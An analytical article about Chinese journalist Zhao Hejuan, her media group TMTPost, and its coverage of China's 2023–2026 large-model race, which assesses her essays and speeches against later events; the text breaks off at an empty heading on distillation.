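# Zhao Hejuan and TMTPost's coverage of China's large-model race

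## Zhao Hejuan, TMTPost and the warning of February 2023

Zhao Hejuan is a Chinese journalist turned entrepreneur. She founded TMTPost (钛媒体), a Beijing group that publishes technology and business news, and is its chairperson and chief executive. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, she has commented publicly on whether Chinese companies can match American ones in artificial intelligence, and her newsroom has reported on the companies that are trying. She gave an early and blunt version of her view on 10 February 2023 in the essay *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*. She argued that China was far behind and that its complacency was making matters worse.

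### A reporter with a business to run

Zhao came to AI from business journalism. Columbia Global Centers' *Hejuan Zhao* lists earlier jobs at Caixin, Caijing and CBN, three Chinese business news organisations, and a book, *The Invisible Thief*, about inside dealings at China's telecoms companies. *A TV Legend and Myth, Yang Rui, Joins TMTPost* (Sun, 2020) adds that she was an investigative reporter at Caixin and founded TMTPost with Liu Xiangming. Neither account mentions any work in AI research. Her authority on the subject comes from watching the industry for a long time and knowing many of the people in it.

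TMTPost started in December 2012 and soon looked for income beyond news. In November 2017 it announced that it would become a "tech knowledge and data service provider". It began selling expert columns at 199 yuan a year and single classes at 9.9 yuan, and claimed more than 30 million subscribers across its channels. Three years later it aimed to become China's Bloomberg. By January 2022, according to Chan (2022), in *Renowned Financial News Veteran Zhang Yong Joins TMTPost*, it had four main businesses: news media, data on technology stocks, a network of technical experts, and a line of "technology IP and creative product" services. Li (2022), in *TMTPost Group Sets up South China Headquarters in Shenzhen*, writes that it also offered to help companies with communication and brand building. TMTPost also holds an annual conference, T-EDGE, which had the BMW 7 Series as a main supporter in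 2024. Its announcements give no revenue for any of these businesses, so it is hard to tell which of them pays for the journalism.

Two of these businesses are relevant to interpreting Zhao's views. TMTPost offers brand-building help to the kinds of companies it reports on. It also has an interest in exchange with other countries. Zhang (2024), in *TMTPost Embarks on a New Journey After 12 Years*, reports that foreign guests made up a third of T-EDGE's speakers and panellists that year, and that the group had opened offices in Hong Kong and Silicon Valley. Zhao may well have argued for such exchange in 2023 without any of this in mind, but her company stood to gain from it.

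TMTPost also uses the technology. In March 2024, it said that its staff were using in-house tools that turn text into images and video, and that it was testing its own financial model (TMTPost, 2024).

### What a large model is, and why ChatGPT came as a surprise

A large model (大模型) is a very large neural network trained on broad data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. The models behind chatbots are trained mostly on text. Kahn (2023) explains in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the network learns from an enormous body of human writing how likely words are to appear together in a given context, which is enough for it to translate, summarise and write. OpenAI's GPT-3 had more than 175 billion of these adjustable numbers, but users found it hard to steer. OpenAI therefore created ChatGPT by refining its model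 with reinforcement learning, a method of trial, error and reward, using human dialogue as the source of feedback.

Older commercial AI mostly did tasks such as translating text or recognising images. Mackenzie (2023), in *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries*, distinguishes such programs from generative ones, which produce new text or images. The Chinese industry calls the second kind AIGC, short for AI-generated content. In a May 2024 speech, Zhao (2024), in *TMTPost CEO*, called the earlier period "AI 1.0" and the era of AIGC "AI 2.0". Her 2023 essay doesn't use those labels, but its argument already depends largely on the distinction.

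ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, which by Kahn's account startled even OpenAI's executives. Excitement built more slowly in China. In *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?*, an article on whether ChatGPT could revive technology investing, Liu recalls that only a small circle of enthusiasts was discussing the chatbot in December 2022. Liu expected interest to fade, as it had with the metaverse. Two months later everyone was talking about ChatGPT, and shares linked to it were rising by the daily limit. These included shares in the security company 360, which had said the week before that its own technology was only slightly better than GPT-2, a model two generations behind. Most of the people caught up in the excitement could not officially use ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China or Hong Kong, as Gordon (2023) noted from Hong Kong in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative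 A.I. ‘arms race’*. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* mentions ways around the restriction.

Specialists disagreed about how much ChatGPT mattered. In *ChatGPT*, the newsletter ChinaTalk translated several early reactions, including a TMTPost article on why China needed its own OpenAI. In that article Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, called OpenAI's control of its key model a bottleneck for China and asked why Chinese teams were not building their own. Li Di, who ran the chatbot company Xiaoice, was calmer. He regarded ChatGPT as a refinement of an existing model and thought others could accumulate the same experience as OpenAI. TMTPost had therefore published a call for a Chinese response before its chief executive wrote hers.

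### From a WeChat quarrel to the kindergarten

Zhao begins with an argument in a WeChat group, where a well-known scholar, whom she does not name, had written that decoupling between China and the United States was "not a big deal at all", because it would force China to make its own scientific advances. Others often said that whoever gave up so big a market would lose out. Zhao left the group without replying. She compares the debate to one about whether the Earth is flat, and says that an "AI technology explosion" is about to change whole industries and even the rules between countries.

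She begins her case with two events that she says the Chinese public overlooked while arguing about Covid-19. One is AlphaFold2, a system from Google's sister company DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. She dates it to July 2021, when DeepMind published its paper in *Nature* and released the code, but the breakthrough came earlier. Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* describes how DeepMind's John Jumper presented the system at a 2020 competition. Her judgment of its importance has held up, as Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

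The other event is the launch of ChatGPT, and she is careless about its date. She places it in early December 2022 and, two paragraphs later, in late December, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. She gives no source for her figure of 100 million monthly users within two months. Her claim that the public missed ChatGPT fits Liu's memory of December, but it was no longer true by the time she published.

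She then writes that during the previous wave of AI, many Chinese people thought AI meant AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program) and facial recognition. China had produced a crop of start-ups in facial and image recognition, some of which had gone public, and people concluded that the country was level with the rest of the world or even ahead. She calls this "just an illusion". This is the best argument in the essay, and it needs very little data. Recognising a face and composing a paragraph are different tasks, so success at the first is poor evidence of parity in the second. It is also poor evidence of a deficit, so the argument removes a reason for confidence without showing how large the gap was.

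Zhao describes the size of the gap by comparing the two countries to schoolchildren. The Americans "have graduated from the elementary school", while the Chinese are "still telling a funny story in a kindergarten". She says the gap looks like a few years but is really "many years" in scientists, researchers and accumulated data. In May 2024 she would talk in terms of a decade. She gives no figures for these and compares no Chinese model with an American one. Her evidence is circumstantial. She says Nvidia's share price had soared while most chip companies did badly, and that its self-declared Chinese rivals were nowhere to be seen. She also cites Damus, a decentralised social media app then climbing the American download charts, though it has little to do with AI.

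In April 2023, Zhang Zhihua (2023) of Peking University raised a similar worry on firmer grounds. He attributed China's shortage of first-rate people in algorithms and engineering to the institutional separation of computer science and statistics, and to researchers' preference for fields that gave quick results. Zhao mostly blames an attitude, while Zhang names causes that someone could check or fix, though he too gives no measure of the gap.

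### The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

Zhao then turns to OpenAI's finances, which she sees as proof that the company's ideals would outlast its investors. The details of the deal came from leaks. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) first reported the planned investment. The companies confirmed a deal two weeks later, but Capelouto's *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI* (2023) noted that they gave no exact sum. Kahn gave the fullest public account, based on documents that *Fortune* had seen. Zhao and Kahn agree that Microsoft would first take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered $13 billion, but they differ on the terms after that.

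| Term | Zhao | Kahn |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | Microsoft's present shareholding | Microsoft's share of profits once it has recovered its $13 billion |
| $92 billion | The OpenAI profit at which Microsoft's share falls to 49% | The most that Microsoft itself can earn |
| $150 billion | The OpenAI profit at which all shareholders give up their shares | The most that the other investors and employees can earn |
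| Afterwards | The company becomes a non-profit | Investors' shares revert to OpenAI's non-profit foundation |

Some of the confusion had already appeared in the press. Fortune (2023), citing Semafor, had reported that Microsoft would get a 49% "stake", but only after it had recouped its money. Zhao also wrongly calls Microsoft OpenAI's "current owner".

The last row matters most because Zhao concludes from it that OpenAI "will follow its original values" and end as a non-profit. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) also suggested that OpenAI might regain non-profit status after the payouts. But it cited a report that the cap on investor payouts might rise by 20% a year instead of staying fixed, which would double it in about four years. Kahn's documents projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of under $30 million, so even on the terms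 as Zhao understood them, investors would not hand everything back for a long time.

Zhao's forecast, as stated, did not come true. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and dropped the limits on what investors could earn. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers for a possible stock market listing, though Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not settled on a date.

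Zhao expected OpenAI's investors to leave, but they now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* maintains that the company "remains a nonprofit" because the OpenAI Foundation controls the business. The foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every four thousand it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). On paper it also has a veto over new model releases, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* questions how well such safeguards will work.

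### The case for openness

Zhao concludes from the agreement that open source "has nothing to do with politics" and comes from scientists and engineers who believe that technology has no borders. As evidence, she cites ChatGPT's open API and DeepMind's free release of the AlphaFold2 code.

The second example is sound, but the first fails on a point that matters a good deal for China. An API is a connection through which outside programs send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers, and the owner can refuse anyone. OpenAI had not yet offered even an API for ChatGPT; Kahn reports that in January 2023 it had opened a waiting list for paid access. Huang had made the same objection in TMTPost weeks earlier, when he said that China could not easily use a model available only through an API. By May 2024, Zhao herself was describing OpenAI as closed.

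Her practical advice is still sound despite the bad example. She wants Chinese companies and researchers to admit weakness, go abroad, keep up non-governmental exchanges with foreign colleagues, and work in a setting that tolerates failed experiments and waits for results. But this does not answer the scholar in the WeChat group, who claimed that isolation would push China to develop its own technology. That could be true however large the gap was in 2023. To refute him, Zhao would have to show that isolation slows a country down, and she offers only the fable of the tortoise and the hare. Huang drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gap, arguing that China should build its own model because the best one was out of reach. Dozens of Chinese companies were soon building their own.

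Zhao also says almost nothing about the Chinese side of her comparison. She names OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and Nvidia, but no Chinese AI developer, not even Baidu, which was preparing a rival to ChatGPT at the time. The only Chinese product she mentions, apart from TMTPost's own, is WeChat. Readers could not judge from the essay which Chinese company was closest, or what any of them lacked.

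Zhao says nothing about AI safety. She comes closest when she tells the story of a man who used GPT-3 in 2021 to simulate conversations with his dead wife, until OpenAI banned the application. She concludes that the technology was impressive and does not ask why OpenAI stepped in. Others in the Chinese industry were already raising such questions. In the reactions that ChinaTalk translated, Huang wanted models to be truthful and harmless as well as helpful, and Wang Yonggang of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures warned that nobody could yet guarantee the logic of what models wrote. Zhao did call for robust AI governance at a conference in Hong Kong in April 2025, but TMTPost (2025) reported that the danger she cited there was the cost of data breaches.

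## How TMTPost reported the hundred-model war, 2023 to early 2024

Within five weeks of Zhao's essay, the Chinese companies she had left out began releasing chatbots. The Chinese press called the rush the hundred-model war (百模大战). According to Colville's *Hundred Model War*, the phrase was in use by March 2023, and for some it recalls the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a Communist-led campaign against the Japanese army in 1940. TMTPost's reporters covered the launches one company at a time. In June 2023, Lin Zhijia (林志佳) asked in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* whether anybody was paying for the results.

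### How many models, and why so fast

Lin puts the number of Chinese large models at 79, a figure from the "China Large AI Model Map Research Report", which counted models with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). According to Gu (2023), in *人工智能大模型蓬勃发展*, two research bodies tied to China's science ministry led the work on the report and presented the count in Beijing on 28 May 2023. They found teams working on large models in 14 provinces. Organisations in Beijing had released 28 of the models and those in Guangdong 20 (Zhang, *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China’s R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows*, 2023).

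Most of the 79 large language models China launched between 2020 and May 2023 are older than ChatGPT. Li and Baptista give the figures by year in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*: 2 in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023. The United States released 96 over the same period, and China released more than the United States only in 2023, by one model.

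Other counts soon exceeded this one. The consultancy CCID found about 130 Chinese models launched between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in 2023, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023). That leaves 66 from earlier years, close to the ministry researchers' 60, so the two counts differ almost entirely in their figures for 2023. The gap probably reflects both a surge of launches in June and July and looser inclusion rules at CCID. The brokerage CLSA also counted at least 130, as BusinessWorld reported that September. By July 2025 the total was 1,509, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). These totals are a poor measure of quality. Colville cites government statisticians who judged in March 2024 that only about 100 Chinese models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

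Some developers could move quickly because they had started early. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), published in April 2023, reviewed 26 Chinese models. Other developers built on existing models. Developers first pre-train a large model on a huge body of general data, which is expensive, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. According to the essay *人工智能大模型* (2023), the barrier is much lower for a company that can start from somebody else's pre-trained model. The weights of LLaMA, a model from Facebook's parent company Meta, leaked in March 2023, and the essay credits the leak with a number of ChatGPT-style services. Stanford HAI likewise found that many Chinese labs initially built on Meta's open models, whose weights others can download and adapt.

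Companies also launched models for reasons that had little to do with the models themselves. Colville quotes one entrepreneur as saying that AI was being discussed at every industry summit, so a company that stayed out would look inactive.

### Zhipu, Baidu, Alibaba and Moonshot

Zhipu AI was ready first, with a 130-billion-parameter model, GLM-130B, by August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The company grew out of Tsinghua University's KEG laboratory in 2019. It open-sourced a much smaller chat model, ChatGLM-6B, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the laboratory's timeline (Tsinghua KEG, 2023). By October, Zhipu had raised 2.5 billion yuan ($342 million) that year from investors including Alibaba and Tencent (TechNode, 2023). Its advantage was in research, but Tang concedes in *GLM*, a presentation from the same laboratory, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 revealed a generational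 gap with OpenAI.

*Zhipu Accelerating Deployment in Text-to-video Technology* (Sun, 2024), TMTPost's account of the company's year, relies heavily on a speech by Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng. He claimed more than 2,000 partners, 200 of them working closely with Zhipu, and 13 million downloads of ChatGLM-6B. He also acknowledged, Sun reports, that people doubted a company founded by academics could sell its work, and that Zhipu was behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Zhang said that Zhipu's products had to be original and, almost immediately, that its distinguishing feature was to match OpenAI's entire product line. Sun doesn't ask how the two statements fit together. Tang's presentation lists OpenAI's products in one column and Zhipu's equivalents in the next.

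Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after Zhipu. It had an enormous existing audience and the most to lose from a bad demonstration. Zou (2023), in *Baidu's Share Price Tumbles As It Unveils AI-powered Ernie Bot*, reported for TMTPost that the company showed only pre-recorded videos and gave no details of the model's parameters. Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed down 6.36%. Zou suggests that Baidu had learned from Google, whose chatbot Bard had made a costly factual error in February. Zou also says that Ernie Bot's command of language was comparable to that of the best generative models, but offers no test or source. In October, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the new Ernie 4.0 matched GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had 45 million users, against an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT.

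TMTPost also carried a much ruder verdict on the March launch. Mu Ge (2023), in *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会*, compared it to watching the Chinese men's football team, where viewers expect a defeat but are still disappointed by the manner of it. Mu Ge found Li's white belt more eye-catching than the technology, and contrasted the videos with OpenAI's live demonstration of GPT-4, in which the model turned a rough sketch into code for a website. The piece came from an outside outlet, 螺旋实验室 ("Spiral Laboratory"), but at least one other website reposted it under TMTPost's name, so readers could easily mistake it for the newsroom's own opinion.

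Alibaba could sell computing power to everybody else in the race. It began invited tests of its model, Tongyi Qianwen, on 7 April and launched it on 11 April. In its launch statement, *阿里云推出全新 AI 大模型支持企业数智化转型* (2023), Alibaba promised to build the model into all its business applications, let cloud customers make their own versions, and cut the price of two core cloud products. On 3 August it open-sourced a small, seven-billion-parameter version, free for commercial use. TMTPost's *Alibaba Open-Sources its Seven-Billion-Parameter AI Model Similar to Meta’s Llama 2* (2023) discusses this release alongside Meta's and those of Baichuan, a Chinese start-up that had opened two models that summer. The article is candid about Meta's motive, which it says was plainly to catch up with OpenAI and Google. The full Tongyi Qianwen opened to the public in September, after the authorities had approved its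 registration, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023).

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in the spring of 2023, without an established business or long-standing laboratory behind it. In October it released Kimi, an assistant that could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once. TMTPost's *AGI Unicorn Moonshot AI Reportedly Secures $200 Million Financing* (Sun, 2024), published in February 2024, is mostly about the company's funding. It relays another outlet's story that Moonshot was raising $200 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and says the company would neither confirm nor deny it. That same month Moonshot raised $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The earlier story therefore either concerned a different round or gave far too low a figure. Later that year, the South China Morning Post credited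 TMTPost with first reporting Moonshot's next round.

### Lin Zhijia's article of 23 June 2023

Lin's article came out about 200 days after ChatGPT's release. In the subtitle, Lin accuses Chinese developers of building models with PowerPoint while struggling to find uses for them. Lin argues that they had held plenty of launch events and talked at length about their technology, but had said very little about customers.

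An industry insider told Lin about a listed company that had bought access to an internet giant's model, advertised as able to make a slide deck in three minutes. The system crashed as soon as the company connected to it. At a forum in Shanghai, an unnamed founder of an AI company complained that the dozen or so language models of recent months were much alike and none was ready to sell. Lin opens the article with a version of this complaint, so the verdict that Chinese models had "not yet reached a commercially available level" came originally from a competitor.

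Lin then looks for revenue. SenseTime, an established AI company, had disclosed only ten or so customers for its large models. Mobvoi, which the English version calls "UM Question", had filed for a Hong Kong listing, and Lin found no specific revenue from large models in its prospectus. Lin infers from this that generative AI was unlikely to earn much for the moment. Checking a prospectus is better reporting than repeating a launch speech, but this one could hardly show whether large models were earning money, because the revenue Lin cites from it is for 2022 and Mobvoi announced its model in April 2023.

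The interviewees disagree about what the shortage of customers meant:

- Yao Wei of the cloud company Capitalonline said that no amount of training would help a model that had no paying customers.
- Huang Wei, the head of a speech-technology company, replied in effect that it was too early to judge. His firm had only just put a stronger product on sale, and customers take time to buy new technology.
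- Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, saw no insurmountable technical barrier and thought China's strength lay in turning technology into products.
- Wei Zhe, an investor, would not touch large models at all, because he expected no more than two winners in China.

Some manufacturers told Lin that they planned to work with an AI company long enough to learn its methods and then build their own teams.

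In the article, Zhang Xin, co-founder of a computing company, estimated that training a model like GPT-3 for a month on a cluster of about a thousand chips cost more than $12 million. Prices of training chips had risen by over 25% in half a year, and nobody had yet trained a large model commercially on Chinese chips. Dai Wenyuan of the AI company Fourth Paradigm recommended smaller models built for a single field to customers with less to spend.

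Much of Lin's evidence that the models were unreliable concerns ChatGPT, so it is weaker than it looks. At an event held by the speech-recognition company iFlytek, ChatGPT recommended treating closed-angle glaucoma with atropine, which can make the condition worse. A finance executive complained about ChatGPT's arithmetic. Such errors are good reasons for a hospital or bank to be careful, but they don't explain why OpenAI had customers and Chinese developers did not. The English version is also a rough translation, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named as "Ultraman" and Huang, who founded Unisound, named as the founder of its rival iFlytek.

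The main diagnosis held up well. In September, investors and analysts quoted by BusinessWorld also said the models were too similar and lacked viable businesses, and by December Caixin reported that the industry had turned from launching models to finding customers. In July 2024 even Robin Li called the hundred-model war a huge waste of computing power, though he had an interest in seeing fewer rivals. Lin's closing judgement that start-ups had little chance now looks wrong. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and in May that year Zhou valued four of the five leading start-ups, including Moonshot, at over 100 billion yuan each in *千亿估值之上 “大模型五强”直面商业大考*.

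### What the reports counted as success

None of the five staff articles gives a benchmark score, a model's result on a standard test. This is a serious gap in coverage of a technical race, since it leaves readers to judge the models by company claims or share prices. Zou measures Baidu's launch by the company's share price. The Alibaba article is about openness and the number of parameters, though Alibaba had never disclosed the size of its full model. Sun's article on Moonshot reports funding, valuation and the length of text Kimi could read.

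The Zhipu article comes closest to treating original research as an achievement in itself, and lists the laboratory's fields of work. But its figures are for downloads, which are free, and partners, who may not be paying. In the five articles, only Lin tries to find out who had bought anything, but his evidence of satisfied customers comes from a survey of small American businesses.

### Safety and the 2023 rules

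China's regulators published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day Alibaba launched its model. DW's *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival* (2023) reported that the draft required new AI to "reflect socialist values". The final rules took effect that August. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* says they require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. Companies could build models fairly freely but needed approval before opening them to the general public. The first eight approved models, led by Ernie Bot, came out at the end of August, and the list later grew to 117, according to the Berlin think tank MERICS.

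Lin's article mentions none of this, although the draft had been public for ten weeks. The omission weakens the argument, because in June no Chinese chatbot had yet cleared the approval process, and that was one reason none was earning much from consumers. The lack of approval explains less about corporate customers, who were Lin's main concern.

The article discusses safety in terms of accuracy and a bank representative's worry about data security. Lin cites Altman's appearance before the US Congress that May, but mentions only his remarks on languages other than English, not his proposal at the same hearing that the government license the most powerful models.

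The Alibaba article has one sentence on safety, which repeats Meta's argument that open models are safer because outsiders can test them and find faults. It omits the usual objection that outsiders can also remove the safeguards. Zou and Sun discuss neither safety nor the rules. Zhang Peng tells Sun that Zhipu's products must be "controllable", but in the Chinese industry this usually means not dependent on foreign suppliers. Five articles are too few to show how TMTPost covered the rules elsewhere, but they show that its reporters could describe a launch, a funding round or the whole market without mentioning regulation.

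### Whether Zhao steered the coverage

As founder and chief executive, Zhao had the authority to set the newsroom's line, but none of the five staff articles mentions her or describes any assignment, instruction or edit of hers. Her titles are the only link between her and these particular judgements, and they are not evidence that she made the judgements herself.

The contents don't settle the matter either. Lin shares Zhao's low opinion of China's position, but Zhao had written about a national gap, while Lin names companies and asks about their customers. Yao and the investor Kai-Fu Lee both talk of "AI 2.0" in Lin's article, but this was almost a year before Zhao's speech of May 2024, so they weren't echoing that speech. Zhao gave her own verdict on the large number of Chinese models in the same speech.

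## The May 2024 speech on five misconceptions about China's catch-up

Zhao assessed the hundred-model war in a speech to fellow alumni of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. TMTPost published an edited English text on 20 May 2024. She was answering a guest who had argued the day before that China's quick response to ChatGPT proved it was close behind the United States. The argument was common at the time. Ten days earlier, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) had presented a debate among Chinese policy experts about the same gap. Zhao disagreed with the guest and listed five beliefs that she thought misled the optimists.

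### Copying a model and creating the next one

The first belief is that China trails by only one or two years. People who held it pointed out that Chinese companies had soon produced their own versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Zhao objects that these gaps reflect how quickly American companies release new generations, not what Chinese companies can do by themselves. A company that takes two years to reproduce each of its rival's models will look two years behind, whether it could have invented the next one itself in three years or never.

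Her example is GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Without it to learn from, she says, "we might not be able to develop a similar model in a decade". Once it was out, she estimates, China might need two or three years to catch up by copying it.

TMTPost ran the speech under the headline "China Lags Behind U.S. by 10 Years in AI Race", but Zhao doesn't say this in the published text. Besides the GPT-5 example, she mentions ten years once, when she says China would find it very hard to build up its chips, models and data adequately in that time. Neither remark is an estimate of the current gap, and she had just called it misleading to describe the gap in years. The headline therefore reflects her argument poorly, though she may have approved it, since the article carries her byline.

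Chinese companies have since copied faster than she expected. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind in May 2025, but considered China unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported a similar conclusion from Stanford in April 2026. According to Qiu Bing (2026), in *同题异解*, an essay on the two countries' different paths, only about 2.7 percentage points separated their best models on combined tests in March 2026. A difference in points can't be converted into years, but this one is hard to reconcile with a lag of two or three years.

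GPT-5 also fell short of Zhao's prediction that its impact would match or exceed that of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told her in an interview for *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025) that GPT-5 had disappointed him and was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been.

Her claim about creation is much harder to test, because nobody can observe how long China would have taken to build a model that OpenAI had already released. Some Chinese developers nonetheless shared her worry. In January 2026 the heads of several Chinese laboratories met in Beijing at a summit that Zhipu co-hosted, which ChinaTalk described in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued there that Chinese companies do well on public tests with open models, while the most advanced American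 work stays closed and out of sight. The gap could therefore be growing even though it appears to shrink. Zhipu had just listed on the stock market, so Tang had little commercial reason to play down its position.

### Patents, papers and researchers

The second belief is that China leads because it has the most AI patents and talent. Zhao accepts that China publishes the most AI papers and files the most patents, but says it trails the United States, Germany, Canada and Britain in top-tier and highly cited papers. Her distinction is sound, since a large number of papers can contain few important ones. She showed the audience a chart, but the published text doesn't identify it.

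Her figure for researchers is just as hard to trace, because she names no source and doesn't define "top-tier". She says that in 2022 China had about a fifth as many top-tier AI researchers as the United States, and that the gap may have widened since. Qiu reports that in 2024 about 38% of top researchers had taken their first degrees in China, while about 59% worked for American institutions. If Zhao's ratio still held, about 12% would have worked in China. Qiu's figures are compatible with that share, but also with one three times as large, because about 41% of the researchers worked outside American institutions. China's standing also depends on how researchers are counted, since it looks far stronger as a place that educates them than as one that employs them.

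Her guess that the gap was widening now looks doubtful. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) covered a study, co-authored by a UN industrial development office, that examined a decade of AI research and found China was catching up. Rogelberg also reports that the flow of experts to the United States had dropped to a very low level.

In a speech in Barcelona, published as *Edge AI Will Transform the Technological Foundation of Industrial Intelligence* (2025), Zhao promoted edge AI, which runs on or near the device that collects the data. To show China's strength, she said that 37% of the world's edge-AI patents originated there, but she gave no figure for their quality. She had warned against this kind of evidence ten months earlier.

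### Chips and data

Many Chinese commentators blamed China's lag on a shortage of computing power, which American export controls had made worse. Zhao agreed that this was a bottleneck, but said China also lacked original models and usable data. She cited a scientist advising China's weather service who considered almost all of its historical data useless because nobody had organised it into a form computers could process.

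She then says that the Chinese data market makes up less than 1% of the global one. She gives no source, and the figure could refer to money spent on data, the volume stored or the amount of usable text. She next says that most of the world's mainstream data is in English, which suggests that she has language in mind, but a language's share of text doesn't measure the size of a market. A shortage of Chinese text also doesn't stop a Chinese company from training on English. Companies that built on Meta's open models started with networks already trained mostly on English.

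Later evidence suggests that chips matter more than she allowed. At the January summit Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing capacity for advanced research might be 10 to 100 times China's. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) also reported on the compute gap that month. In November 2026 DeepSeek began rationing its chatbot, citing a lack of computing power. According to an outside contributor's article in TMTPost, *DeepSeek限额，C端付费的前奏？* (2026), the company capped a single input at about 40,000 characters, set daily quotas and stopped users from continuing long conversations that had been inactive for more than a week. These limits affect running a finished model, not training it, but they show that a company with a strong model still needs chips.

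Even so, few people who study the question blame chips alone. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, told Feng Xue (2026) in an interview about China's difficulties, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？*, that Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American ones. She listed weaknesses in core technology, industrial use and the surrounding ecosystem. Her assessment is close to Zhao's diagnosis two years earlier.

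### Open models and the test of originality

Zhao dismissed the argument over whether open or closed models were better, comparing them to Android and iOS, which both have their uses. In her view, closed models performed better and helped a company like OpenAI concentrate its money on reaching AGI, while open models were indispensable for wide use. She thought the important question was whether Chinese developers could create something original.

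This doesn't fit well with another part of the speech, where she names open source as the main reason Chinese companies built their own models so quickly. If that is right, the choice between open and closed matters a great deal to a country that is catching up. The choice later mattered to China's influence too. Qiu argues that Chinese companies released open models because they lacked the computing power and brands of their American rivals, and that cheap models anyone could run won them users abroad, including American developers. In November 2025, Fortune wrote that open models, particularly Chinese ones, might be starting to edge out closed American ones. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, caution that China's consensus in favour of openness may be less durable than its laboratories think.

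Zhao judges the hundred-model war by originality. In her view, a hundred models, or even a thousand, are no problem if each contributes something inventive in its own field, but China doesn't need so many if they only imitate one another at a low level. She is more lenient than Robin Li, who complained about wasted computing power. Her standard also differs from Lin Zhijia's question about customers, because originality doesn't determine whether a model makes money.

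The test is hard to apply because Zhao doesn't say whether the new element has to be a training method, a network design or merely a useful product, or who should judge. It could be read loosely enough that almost any developer would pass, or so strictly that many American companies would fail.

She doesn't apply the test to anyone either. The published speech names no Chinese developer as a likely competitor, and no later statement of hers backing one has come to light. In Barcelona she called a partnership between Huawei's Ascend chip business and SenseTime "a great example" of open collaboration on tools for small models. A month later, in Hong Kong, she cited DeepSeek as a company that had raised the profile of its home city, Hangzhou. She wasn't assessing in either remark which company can compete with OpenAI.

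DeepSeek is still the obvious case for Zhao's test. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company in nearly her terms, saying it was entering the Americans' game "as an innovator with an original contribution, not as followers" (Sun, 2025, *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*). Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the AI company 01.AI, praised DeepSeek for working out how OpenAI had trained a model to reason and then publishing the method (Liang and Li, 2025, *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*). That is both imitation and a contribution, a combination Zhao's test doesn't allow for. In TMTPost's *Nvidia CEO Applauds DeepSeek During Beijing Visit* (2025), Jensen Huang called DeepSeek's work "A-plus quality science", though he sells chips and was speaking to a Chinese audience.

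An American company has since copied DeepSeek, which is more telling. TMTPost's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* (2026), a July article by the outside contributor 字母AI, reports that Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, also used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other open models. Inkling still scored below Kimi and Zhipu's GLM on several tests and cost more to use.

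### The dispute over distillation

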